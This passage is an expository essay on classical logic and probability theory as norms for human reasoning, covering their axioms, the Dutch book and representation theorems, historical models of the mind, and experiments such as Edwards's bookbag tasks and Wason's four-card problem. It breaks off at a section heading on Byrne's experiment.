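# Classical logic and probability as the foundation of cognitive science, and the experiments that challenge it

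## The rules of logic and probability, and what counts as breaking them

Classical logic specifies which conclusions follow with certainty from which premises, and classical probability specifies how degrees of uncertainty must be consistent with one another. Researchers in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists, adopted both as their account of good reasoning. Many also took them as a fair first description of how people think. Logic dates back to antiquity, and probability theory and decision theory to the seventeenth century (Hahn, 2026, *Human Rationality in Research*).

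From the 1950s onward, experimenters found people drawing inferences, choosing gambles and estimating chances in ways that do not fit classical logic and probability theory. Some researchers concluded that people reason badly. Others blamed the experiments, and still others built new theories: logics with different rules, measures of belief that do not add up as probabilities do, models in which people count remembered cases, and a version of probability that uses the mathematics of quantum physics. Much of the disagreement is about whether a given answer breaks a rule at all, and settling that requires knowing exactly what the rules are.

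### Statements, truth tables and valid arguments

Logic deals with statements, which are sentences that are either true or false. The textbook *forall x* (Magnus, Button and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes questions and commands but includes matters of opinion such as "Rhubarb is tasty". Classical logic has no third value, so "This man is bald" must be either true or false even if he is a borderline case.

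The words "not", "and", "or" and "if... then" build longer statements out of shorter ones. In classical logic the truth of the longer statement depends only on the truth of its parts, and a truth table sets out every combination:

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
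| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

"Or" here includes the case where both parts are true. The last column puzzles most newcomers because it makes "if A then B" true whenever A is false. Magnus and colleagues take an argument for this column from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. In her example, Lara has drawn some shapes, and someone who has not seen them claims that if any shape is grey, it is circular. Only a grey shape that is not a circle can refute the claim, so any shape that is not grey is consistent with it. If the truth of a conditional depends only on the truth of its parts, it must therefore have this column.

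The truth of an everyday conditional often depends on more than whether its parts are true. It is true that if Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 election, she would have been the first woman president of the United States, but false that if she had won, she would have turned into a helium balloon, even though both parts of each conditional are false. These examples concern what would have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) reports no consensus on whether the truth table captures the plain "if" of "if it rains, the match is off". An experimenter who marks answers by the truth table is therefore assuming a disputed account of "if".

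An argument is valid when there is no case in which all its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Logicians call such a case a counterexample. Two valid forms turn up constantly in the psychology of reasoning:

- Modus ponens: if A then B; A; therefore B.
- Modus tollens: if A then B; not B; therefore not A.

The truth table shows that modus ponens and modus tollens are both valid. The premises of modus ponens are all true only in the first row, where B is also true. The premises of modus tollens are all true only in the last row, where A is false. Logic in Action's *Propositional Logic* illustrates modus tollens with a doctor who promises that a patient who takes the medicine will get better. The patient has not got better, so the patient has not taken it. A valid argument can still have a false premise, and the doctor may be wrong about the medicine.

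Magnus and colleagues warn against this argument: if the driver did it, the maid didn't; the maid didn't; therefore the driver did. It is invalid because a third person may be guilty. This mistake, inferring A from "if A then B" and B, is called "affirming the consequent", and the third row of the table is the counterexample. The same row is also a counterexample to "denying the antecedent", which is inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A".

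Classical logic also includes the distributive law, which will be important later. It makes "A and (B or C)" equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". For example, coffee with either milk or sugar is either coffee with milk or coffee with sugar. If C is "not B", then "B or C" is always true, so the law makes A equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and not B)".

### The axioms of probability and what follows from them

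The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability its standard axioms in a German monograph of 1933. Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation, begins with a set of elementary outcomes and treats every event as a set of them. Two tosses of a coin have four outcomes: HH, HT, TH and TT. The event "the same side twice" is the set containing HH and TT. Each event A then gets a number P(A), under three conditions:

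1. P(A) is never negative.
2. The set of all outcomes has probability 1.
3. If A and B have no outcome in common, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Kolmogorov listed five axioms for the finite case, two of which specify which sets count as events, and added a sixth for infinitely many events. He based the other three on counting. If an event happens m times in n trials, the ratio m/n cannot be negative. Some outcome occurs in every trial, and the number of times either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their counts.

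Probabilities can be assigned to statements as well as to sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out the version for statements, in which the second axiom gives probability 1 to every truth of classical logic. Probability theory thus incorporates classical logic, and Hahn points out that errors in classical logic also violate probability theory. Under probability theory, someone who is certain of the premises of a valid argument must also be certain of its conclusion.

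The rules that experimenters test follow in a few lines. A and not-A never overlap, and together they cover every outcome, so by the third and second axioms

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

This is binary complementarity. Next, the distributive law splits A into "A and B" and "A and not B". These exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

This is the law of total probability. Neither term on the right can be negative, so neither can exceed the total, which gives the conjunction rule:

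P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe the conjunction rule as "perhaps the simplest and the most basic qualitative law of probability". Their reason, which is the one in the axioms, is that every possibility in which both A and B hold is also one in which A holds.

The role of the distributive law is easy to miss because the law seems obvious for sets. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) argues that classical probability tacitly assumes a person answers the questions about A and B from one common list of possibilities. If the two questions call for different lists, the distributive law can fail, and the law of total probability then fails too. Complementarity still holds because it concerns a single question. Whether minds ever work this way is an empirical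 question, but the derivation shows that a rival theory would have to reject the distributive law.

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given another. Kolmogorov defines it as a ratio:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

The overlap "A and B" is the same event in either order, so P(A) × P(B given A) and P(B) × P(A given B) are equal. Dividing both by P(B) yields Bayes' rule:

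P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B).

Usually, A is a hypothesis and B is a piece of evidence. P(A) is then the prior probability, or base rate, which Bayes' rule updates using the evidence. People seldom know P(B) directly, but they can calculate it by total probability, as P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A). In this form, Bayes' rule also depends on the distributive law.

### A hundred people, two traits

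An invented group of 100 people makes all this concrete.

| | Second language | One language only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays an instrument | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Plays none | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Suppose we draw one person at random from the 100 in the table, and let A be "plays an instrument" and B "speaks a second language". Then P(A) is 0.20 and P(not A) is 0.80, which sum to 1. P(A and B) is 0.12, which is less than P(A) or P(B). It could never exceed either, whatever numbers were in the table, because everyone who does both is counted among the players and among the second-language speakers. The law of total probability corresponds to adding along the table's rows and columns. The 12 players who speak a second language and the 8 who don't make up the 20 players, and those same 12 and the 24 second-language speakers who don't play make up the 36 second-language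 speakers. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the 12 twice, so P(A or B) is 0.20 + 0.36 − 0.12 = 0.44.

Of the 20 players, 12 speak a second language, so P(B given A) is 0.60. Of the 36 people who speak a second language, the same 12 are players, so P(A given B) is one third. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since 0.60 × 0.20 / 0.36 = 1/3. The two conditional probabilities are far apart, but they are easy to confuse in conversation.

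The table also shows that the probability of an "if" statement depends on how "if" is read. Take the statement "if this person plays an instrument, she speaks a second language". On the truth-table reading, it is false only for the 8 players who speak one language, so its probability is 0.92, most of which comes from the 80 people who play nothing. On the conditional reading, its probability is the proportion of players who speak a second language, which is 0.60. Someone who answers "60 per cent" is therefore wrong on the first reading but right on the second.

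### Rules for choosing

Decisions depend on values as well as probabilities. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability, and according to decision theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.4 has an expected utility of 40 for someone who values every dollar equally, so that person should prefer it to a sure $35. Someone else may value the hundredth dollar much less than the first and take the $35 without breaking any rule. Because people's values differ, a single choice seldom shows that someone has broken a rule, so experimenters usually look for two choices that no set of values could justify together.

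Under the sure-thing principle, if you prefer X to Y whether or not an event happens, you should prefer X before you know whether it will happen. A traveller who would choose the train over the car in both rain and dry weather should choose the train without waiting for the forecast. The principle follows from expected utility. The expected utility of each option is the average of its values in rain and in dry weather, weighted by the chance of each, so an option that is better in both cases has the higher average. The principle assumes that the choice does not affect the event, just as the choice of transport does not affect the weather. The law of total probability splits a probability into cases in the same way.

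Description invariance requires that two descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. For example, a shopper should want a pack of mince equally whether the label reads "80% lean" or "20% fat". The corresponding law in logic lets one replace any part of a statement with an equivalent part. Classical probability meets the invariance requirement automatically because it assigns probabilities to sets, and a set is the same however anyone describes it. But people receive questions in words, so Busemeyer and colleagues use separate symbols for the question a participant hears and the mathematical event the experimenter means.

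### Norms, answers and processes

A rule of this kind can be normative, as a standard for how people should reason. It can also be descriptive, as a prediction of what answers people will give or a hypothesis about the mental process behind those answers. A rule can fail in either descriptive use and still hold as a standard. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) distinguishes the normative and descriptive projects from a third, evaluative project, which measures how far actual reasoning meets the standard. The usual standard is what the philosopher Edward Stein called the "Standard Picture", on which people ought to follow principles drawn from logic, probability theory and decision theory.

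People can reach the same answer by different processes, so answers and processes need separate treatment. Asked for the chance that someone in the group above both plays and speaks a second language, one person may multiply 0.20 by 0.60, while another may think of a hundred acquaintances and count. Both answer 12 per cent, but only the first has used a rule of probability. So a formula that fits people's answers well is not yet evidence that they compute it.

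Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. In *On the study of statistical intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) distinguish errors of application, where people accept a rule but fail to use it, from errors of comprehension, where they do not see that the rule is valid. One of them asked squash players whether a better player should prefer a game to 9 points or to 15. Most thought it made no difference. When told that a fluke result is less likely in a longer game, just as in a larger sample, nearly all agreed at once that they had been mistaken. They knew the principle but had not recognised that it applied to squash. Kahneman and Tversky also warn that an apparent error may be a misunderstanding by the participant or the experimenter. Participants expect a questioner to be relevant and informative, as in ordinary conversation, so they may draw conclusions from the mere fact that a question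 includes a detail.

### Coherence, accuracy and the design of experiments

Kahneman and Tversky note that an experimenter can show an error by comparing an answer with either an established fact or an accepted rule. Comparing it with a fact tests accuracy, while many of the rules above test coherence, which is whether a person's judgements agree with one another. Someone who guesses that half of the 100 people play an instrument, half speak a second language and a quarter do both is coherent but badly wrong. Estimates of 20 per cent for players and 81 per cent for non-players are nearly right, but they are incoherent because they add up to 101 per cent. The axioms allow the first set of guesses because the only starting probabilities they fix are 1 for the whole set of possibilities and 0 for the impossible.

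Overconfidence is a failure of accuracy. Samuels and colleagues report that people who say they are 100 per cent sure of their answers to hard general-knowledge questions are typically right about 80 per cent of the time. Psychologists need to know the correct answers to detect overconfidence, but not to test coherence. They can therefore test coherence with questions about a fictional person, about whom there are no facts to get wrong.

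Testing coherence takes at least two judgements, which can come from the same people or from different ones. In a within-subject design, each participant makes both, so the experimenter can count how many contradict themselves by rating "A and B" as more probable than A. But seeing the two questions together may reveal what is being tested. Kahneman and Tversky observe that participants tend to treat whatever varies between questions as relevant to the answer, so the design can create the intuition it is meant to measure. They cite a study by Baruch Fischhoff and Maya Bar-Hillel in which people responded to useless base rates when nothing else differed between the problems.

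In a between-subject design, one group judges A and another judges "A and B". No participant sees both questions, so the answers are closer to what people would think unprompted. Kahneman and Tversky's example is an experiment by Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett, who showed people an interview with a supposed prison guard, either humane or brutal. Some viewers learned that the guard was typical and others that he was highly unusual, yet the interview shifted both groups' views of guards in general by almost the same amount. No individual answer was wrong, but comparing the groups revealed an error that few participants would have defended.

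A between-subject design cannot directly show that any individual is inconsistent. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is, on a scale from 1 to 10, and another group to rate 221. The average rating for 9 was higher. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compare 9 with small numbers and 221 with large ones. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (2019) and found the same reversal (6.10 for 9 against 4.51 for 221), but it came from the scale, because more than half of those who saw 9 gave it a 9. On a slider without numbers, 221 was rated higher, 3.79 to 2.61.

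Birnbaum's general worry still applied after the correction. On the same slider, Leong and colleagues found that 9 scored higher than 009, and −2 scored higher than 2 (2.37 against 1.58), presumably because a minus sign makes people think of all the negative numbers. We can safely assume that no participant believed −2 was the larger number. Percentages are less open to such shifts than ratings from "very very small" to "very very large", because 30 per cent is meant to be the same quantity for everyone. But two groups can still understand the question differently.

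## Why logic and probability became the model of the mind, 1854 to 1967

Researchers adopted logic as a model of the mind mainly because thinking seemed to consist of operations on symbols, which neurons seemed able to carry out. They adopted probability mainly because people who break its rules can suffer for it, for example by accepting bets that are certain to lose them money. Psychologists did not compare people's probability judgements with calculated answers on a large scale until the 1960s, and at first the two agreed fairly well.

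### Boole's algebra and Frege's objection

The English mathematician George Boole published *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* in 1854. He wrote that he aimed to find the laws of "those operations of the mind by which reasoning is performed", to extend the same method to probability, and to learn something about the human mind in the process.

Traditional logicians had catalogued the valid arguments of a few simple forms. Boole's algebra could handle arguments of any complexity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole*. Its letters stand for classes of things. If x is the class of good things and y the class of wise things, then xy is the class of things that are both, 1 is everything, and 1 − x is everything that is not good. In *The Calculus of Logic* (1848), Boole treated multiplication as the mental act of picking out the members of one class that also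 belong to another. The order of picking makes no difference, so xy = yx, just as "good wise man" means the same as "wise good man". Picking out the good things from the good things changes nothing, so xx = x. Boole derived the law of contradiction from this supposed fact about a mental act, since xx = x implies that x(1 − x) = 0, which means that nothing is both good and not good.

Khrennikov (2015), in *Quantum-like modeling of cognition*, calls Boole's algebra the first mathematical model of thinking and notes that events in Kolmogorov's probability theory combine by the same rules. But Boole did no experiments, and based his claims about the mind on introspection and on how languages combine words. If the order in which people made selections did affect the result, Boole's law xy = yx would be wrong about how people think, even though it would still hold for classes.

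The German logician Gottlob Frege used that gap to object to psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are generalisations about how people think. John Stuart Mill had held this view, and *What Should the Logic Formalizing Human Cognition Look Like?* (Rudnicki and Łukowski, 2024) quotes his description of logic as "a part or branch of psychology". Frege replied in 1893 with the law that every object is identical with itself. He argued that a psychological logician would have to read this law as a report that people in 1893 cannot acknowledge an object as different from itself (Evnine, 2019, *Frege on the Relations between Logic and Thought*). That report could become false if people changed, but the law could not. In a draft of 1897, excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege wrote that logic is about how people "must think if they are not to miss the truth",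 not how they do think.

On this view logic is normative and not descriptive, so its truth gives no reason to expect people to follow it.

Evnine thinks Frege separated logic from thought less completely than this suggests. On Evnine's reading, Frege's work contains an argument that thought is necessarily somewhat logical, because logic sets norms for thought and nothing counts as thinking unless it at least partly conforms to them. A person who accepted every contradiction and drew no conclusions from anything would hardly have beliefs. In 1884 Frege wrote that if we deny a law of logic, thinking itself seems to become impossible. But Linnebo (2003), in *Frege's Conception of Logic*, reads him as holding by 1893 that this explains only why people take the law to be true, which is a matter for psychology. Whichever reading is right, a guarantee that thought is "somewhat" logical is too weak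 to rule out any particular error an experimenter might find.

Following the philosopher Francis Jeffry Pelletier and colleagues, Rudnicki and Łukowski argue that natural selection cannot have fitted minds to logical necessity as such, because something that has always happened affects survival in the same way as something that must happen. They prefer a weaker psychologism, in which experiments can test any logic, classical or not, as a hypothesis about human reasoning.

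### Logic in neurons, programs and adolescents

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a way for a brain to compute with logic. Their idealised neuron either fires or stays silent at each moment, as a statement is either true or false. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs are. A neuron with two excitatory inputs computes "and" if it needs both to be active, and "or" if it needs only one. A neuron that fires constantly unless an inhibitory input is active computes "not". Combining these three operations can produce any truth table, so for every truth table there is a network of these neurons that computes it.

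Real neurons fire at varying rates and change their connections as they learn, and McCulloch and Pitts knowingly left both facts out of their model. A deeper limit of their result is that the same components that can compute logic can also compute fallacies. For example, a neuron that stands for the conclusion A could fire whenever the neurons for "if A then B" and for B are both active. This is an ordinary "and" neuron, but it implements the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

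The Logic Theorist, a computer program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1955 and 1956, proved theorems of logic. It found proofs for 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. It usually worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known result of the form "if A then B" and then tried to prove A, so that B would follow by modus ponens. According to American Scientist's *Frameworks of the Mind* (2026), Simon tested the idea before the program ran on a machine. He gave his wife, his three children and some graduate students a card each with part of the program, and they worked through proofs by following the instructions, without having to see where the proof was going.

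Newell and Simon later proposed, according to American Scientist, that symbols and rules for handling them are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The Logic Theorist supports that proposal better than it supports the idea that people think in valid deductions. Classical logic determined which steps were legal, but there were far too many to try them all, so the program used rules of thumb to choose among them. After the Logic Theorist, Newell and Simon recorded students thinking aloud over logic problems and wrote a second program, the General Problem Solver, to reproduce the transcripts. Because the students had the rules of transformation in front of them, the transcripts are good evidence of how people search for a solution under given rules, but poor evidence that people reason by those rules when nobody has supplied them.

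The Swiss psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget claimed that people do acquire the rules unaided, between the ages of about 11 and 15. In one experiment in *The Growth of Logical Thinking*, published in French in 1955, children were given four flasks of colourless liquid and a dropper containing a fifth, and asked to produce a yellow colour. Mixing the liquids from two particular flasks and the dropper produces the colour. A third flask holds water, and the fourth holds a chemical that removes the colour. Younger children typically tried the dropper with each flask in turn and then poured everything together, which fails because of the fourth flask. Adolescents were more likely to work through the pairs and triples in order, and many kept going after they had found the colour, to learn what the other flasks did.

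Inhelder and Piaget concluded that adolescents have "formal operations", a mental system equivalent to the logic of truth tables. The truth table for two statements has four rows, and each row can be marked true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible connections between the statements. "And", "or" and "if... then" are three of them. Inhelder and Piaget held that adolescents can use all 16 and move between them.

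The behaviour is real, but the explanation goes well beyond it, since a methodical child can list the pairs of flasks without any grasp of truth tables. Piaget retreated somewhat in 1972, when he allowed that some adults might reach formal reasoning only in their own trade or speciality. Someone who can reason logically about car engines but not about chemistry lacks a general command of valid forms, which apply to any subject.

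The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the most general argument for logical structure in 1988, when the older arguments were already under attack. People can understand an unlimited number of thoughts with a finite brain, an ability Fodor and Pylyshyn called productivity. They explained it by rules that combine a small stock of parts. "And", for example, can join any two statements, including statements that already contain "and". Since nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, critics could dismiss productivity as an idealisation, so Fodor and Pylyshyn added an argument that needs only a few thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, which they called systematicity. They explained it by saying that both thoughts consist of the same parts under the same rules, because if each thought were a separate item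 in the mind, a person might well have one and lack the other. They argued that inference is systematic too, since people who infer A from "A and B" do not need a new skill to infer it from "A and B and C".

Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed the argument at neural network models of the mind, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections and have no built-in grammar. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard neural network on a long series of small invented languages. It then combined new words about as systematically as people did. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued that such a network is merely a way of running a symbol system. Even if they are right, their argument supports the claim that thoughts have structure, not classical logic in particular, because "A and B" has the same parts in a logic with three truth values as in a logic with two.

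### The Dutch book argument

The main arguments for probability begin with bets. In *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966), the psychologist Ward Edwards explained a person's probability for an event as the price that person would pay now for a promise of one dollar if the event happens. Suppose a commuter thinks her train is unlikely to be late tomorrow and would pay $0.10 for a promise of one dollar if it is. She finds a delay caused by snow easier to picture, and would pay $0.25 for a promise of one dollar if the train is late and it snows. Her prices break the conjunction rule, which says that lateness and snow together cannot be more probable than lateness alone.

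A bookmaker who knows her prices buys a ticket on A from her for 0.10 and sells her a ticket on "A and B" for 0.25. She is 0.15 down before the night is over, and tomorrow has only three possibilities that matter:

| What happens | The ticket on A, which she sold | The ticket on "A and B", which she bought | Her overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, with snow | she pays 1.00 | she receives 1.00 | −0.15 |
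| Late, without snow | she pays 1.00 | nothing | −1.15 |
| Not late | nothing | nothing | −0.15 |

She loses at least 0.15 however things turn out. A set of bets like this, in which each bet is fair by the person's own prices but the combination is certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey stated the general idea in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book exists against anyone whose prices for a finite set of events violate the rules of probability. For instance, someone who prices a ticket on A at 0.20 and a ticket on not-A at 0.81 will pay 1.01 for a pair that always returns 1.00.

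If a person's betting prices obey the rules of probability, no combination of bets at those prices can lose money in every possible case. Each bet has an expected gain of zero by the person's own probabilities, so any combination of bets does too. A guaranteed loss would make the expected gain negative.

The argument requires the commuter to buy and sell at the same price. A cautious person might pay at most 0.10 for the ticket on A but refuse to sell it for less than 0.30. She would then gain 0.05 from the bookmaker's pair of trades unless the train was late without snow, so she would not face a certain loss. Or she could decline to bet. The argument also assumes that she judges each bet without regard to the others and that she values every dollar equally. The second assumption is why Edwards noted that a measure of utility would be more precise than money.

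Ramsey avoided these objections by treating the loss as a symptom of a fault in the commuter's valuations. Whenever the ticket on "A and B" pays, the ticket on A pays too, so she values the worse ticket above the better one. That is a fault even if she never deals with a bookmaker. This version is more convincing, though it relies on comparing the tickets within one common list of outcomes, and some advocates of quantum probability claim that their rules also avoid Dutch books. Either way, the argument is about what is wrong with prices like hers and doesn't establish how many people have them.

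### The theorems of Cox and Savage

In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox tried to derive probability without mentioning money. He assumed that a degree of belief is a single number, and that logically equivalent statements receive the same number. He also assumed that the number for "not A" depends only on the number for A, and that the number for "A and B" depends only on the number for A and the number for B given A.

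Call the rule that combines these two numbers F. Let x be the belief in A, y the belief in B given A, and z the belief in C given both. Someone can reach "A and B and C" by joining A and B first and then adding C, or by joining B and C first and then adding them to A. The statement is the same, so the two routes must give the same number:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Cox showed that if F is smooth enough, it must be multiplication, possibly after a change of scale. For example, someone who recorded beliefs as logarithms would add them instead of multiplying, but converting the logarithms back restores the usual rule. A similar argument about "not" shows that, on a suitable scale, the numbers for A and not-A sum to 1. Every system of beliefs that meets Cox's conditions therefore follows the rules of classical probability once its numbers are converted to that scale.

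In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that the smoothness condition is needed by constructing a finite set of beliefs that satisfies the other assumptions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Later versions of the proof exclude such cases by requiring a rich enough supply of statements and degrees of belief. The assumption that a single number can represent a degree of belief is more contentious. A person who knows nothing about a coin and a person who has tossed it a thousand times may both give heads a 0.5, which leaves out how much more the second person knows. The assumption about "and" is the most open to challenge as a claim about psychology. If people judge "A and B" partly by how well A and B fit together as a story, then two pairs of statements with identical numbers can receive different judgements, and the function F that the proof relies on does not exist.

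The American statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He defined an act as anything that leads to a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, leads to one outcome in rain and another in dry weather. Savage laid down seven axioms for preferences between acts. Among other things, they require that a person can rank any two acts, that the rankings are not circular, and that preferences obey the sure-thing principle. They also require that which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize, and that the possible states of the world can be divided into events as improbable as one likes.

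Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities. The utilities are also fixed, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. The commuter's choices can reveal her probability that the train will be late. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays $50 if the train is late and one that pays $50 if a ball drawn at random from 100 balls, numbered 1 to 100, has a number no higher than n. If she is indifferent when n is 10, her probability of lateness is 0.10. Because both bets pay the same prize, it does not matter how much she values $50, and the method does not need the Dutch book argument's assumption that each extra dollar is worth the same to her.

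The "as if" matters because a person could satisfy every axiom without having any probabilities or utilities in mind, since Savage constructed both from the pattern of choices. The axioms also require a person to rank every pair of acts, including acts that nobody could perform. Like Cox's and de Finetti's theorems, Savage's is conditional. It describes people whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and only experiments can show whether any such people exist. Experiments with gambles were already casting doubt on the sure-thing principle when Savage published.

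### Bookbags, poker chips and the intuitive statistician

Edwards and colleagues at the University of Michigan began testing people against Bayes' rule in the 1960s. Edwards had trained in psychophysics, where participants make long series of judgements about sights and sounds, and his experiments took a similar form. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, describe the standard task. Participants imagine two bookbags of 100 poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue, the other with 30 red and 70 blue. A coin toss decides which bag the experimenter uses. The experimenter then presents 12 chips, one at a time, as random draws from that bag, with each chip returned before the next draw. After every chip, participants revise their estimate of the probability that the chosen bag is the mainly red one. At the end of the series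 they learn the answer and begin again with another pair of bags. Some experiments collected hundreds of estimates.

Suppose the 12 chips are 8 red and 4 blue. Each red chip is 0.7/0.3 times as likely to come from the mainly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip reverses one red chip exactly. Four red chips are left over, so the odds in favour of the mainly red bag are

(0.7/0.3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1.

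The coin toss made the two bags equally likely at first, so the correct probability is 29.6/30.6, or about 0.97. Participants typically answered between 0.7 and 0.8. The correct answer after drawing only a single red chip would be 0.7.

Edwards called this conservatism. People revised their opinions in the right direction, and usually in proportion to the calculated change, but by too little. In *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), he estimated that people needed two to five observations to revise their opinions as much as the calculation required after one. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966), Phillips and Edwards found that conservatism did not depend on the starting probabilities and stayed constant as the chips accumulated. People were less conservative when each chip carried less information because the two bags were more alike.

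Edwards thought people understood what each chip meant but could not combine the evidence from several chips properly. For the United States Air Force, he had tested a remedy in a simulation where participants read intelligence reports and assessed the threat of war. In the most successful system, people judged only how strongly each report favoured one hypothesis over another, and a computer combined those judgements by Bayes' rule. Edwards found this system at least twice as efficient as the next best. Nobody could calculate the correct answer in the war simulation, but in a smaller experiment where that was possible, the same division of labour gave results close to the optimum. The computer could not have corrected for badly misjudged reports, so the results favour Edwards's explanation.

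They do not prove it, because other causes would also produce cautious answers. Lejarraga and Hertwig mention one such cause, random error. When the correct answer is 0.97, there is much more room to err downwards than upwards, so a person whose judgements are merely noisy will look conservative on average. A participant who suspects that the draws are not random also has good reason to revise an estimate by less than Bayes' rule requires.

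In 1967 the psychologists Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed 110 articles with more than 160 experiments on what they called "man as an intuitive statistician". The participants had estimated averages, variances and correlations, judged the chances of combined events, and revised probabilities in tasks like the one with the bookbags. Peterson and Beach concluded that psychologists could build their models of human inference on probability theory and statistics. They knew about conservatism and other departures from the normative theory, but thought it was a good first approximation to what people do.

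Peterson and Beach's conclusion was about the answers people gave. As the psychologist Craig McKenzie pointed out in 2005, nobody in the 1960s supposed that people who estimated a variance well were averaging squared deviations in their heads. The evidence also came mostly from experiments in which people saw the data piece by piece and had many chances to adjust. Lejarraga and Hertwig examined 604 experiments from before and after the mid-1970s and found that later researchers mostly gave participants a written description and asked for a single answer. They argue that this change helps explain why later researchers judged human reasoning much more harshly. If so, Peterson and Beach's conclusion may hold for people who learn from experience but not for those who read a written problem.

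The idea that logic and probability underlie thought still has prominent defenders. Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton University, reused Boole's title for his 2026 book, *The Laws of Thought*. According to The Transmitter's interview with him (2026), Griffiths's thesis is that logic, probability theory and neural networks are together enough to explain how the mind and brain work. In his account, logic describes thinking with rules and symbols, neural networks explain how a system can learn without being given the rules, and probability, which has guided many models of cognition since 1990, determines what to conclude from incomplete evidence. His examples include a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. As American Scientist describes it, the probability that an animal will treat a new object like a familiar one falls as the psychological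 distance between the two grows, and this holds for humans, rats and pigeons. Such a law makes predictions that could fail, but the broader thesis is harder to test than Boole's was, because an answer that breaks the rules of logic may still fit a probabilistic model, and a neural network can learn to produce answers that fit neither.

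## Experiments on deduction and the replacements for classical logic, 1966 to the present

Inhelder and Piaget claimed that adolescents acquire the whole logic of truth tables, which implies that adults should easily see what would refute an "if... then" statement. In 1966 the British psychologist Peter Wason devised a four-card puzzle that tests this prediction, and most educated adults fail it. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne published an experiment in which people gave up a valid inference after reading one more premise. The two results helped persuade many psychologists that classical logic does not describe how people reason, though psychologists still disagree about which theory should replace it.

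### Wason's four cards

Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might show a D, a K, a 3 and a 7. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must choose the cards they would have to turn over to learn whether the rule is true of these four cards.

The correct choice is the D and the 7. Only a card with a D and a number other than 3 can break the rule, according to the truth table for "if". The D might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7 might have a D. The K cannot break the rule, and neither can the 3, because the rule does not say that only Ds go with 3s. Someone who thinks the rule also works in reverse would have to turn all four cards, so choosing just the D and the 3 is wrong on either reading.

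It is also the most popular choice. In a large experiment that Christoph Stahl and colleagues published in 2008, 99 of 351 participants chose the D and the 3, 92 chose the D alone, and 20, or about 6 per cent, chose the D and the 7. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments with rules of the form "if A then B". Many of these reported only the four most common choices, so the percentages below leave out everyone who chose anything else and overstate how often people succeed.

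| Type of rule | Experiments | A only | A and B | A, B and not-B | A and not-B (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday, such as destinations and transport | 44 | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Permissions and duties | 80 | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

The best-known rule in the last row is "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19", which Richard Griggs and James Cox used in 1982. Each card stands for a person in a bar, with the person's drink on one side and age on the other. Most participants check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, who correspond to the D and the 7.

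Familiarity explains only part of the improvement, since everyday rules about travel help much less than rules about what people may or must do. The drinking rule also changes the question, because participants take it as given and look for people who break it, whereas in Wason's version they have to find out whether the rule is true. Patricia Cheng and colleagues found in 1986 that training in formal rules of inference had no effect on performance, while training about obligations improved it, according to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, which surveys sixteen theories of the task and accompanies a later version of the meta-analysis.

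### Byrne's library

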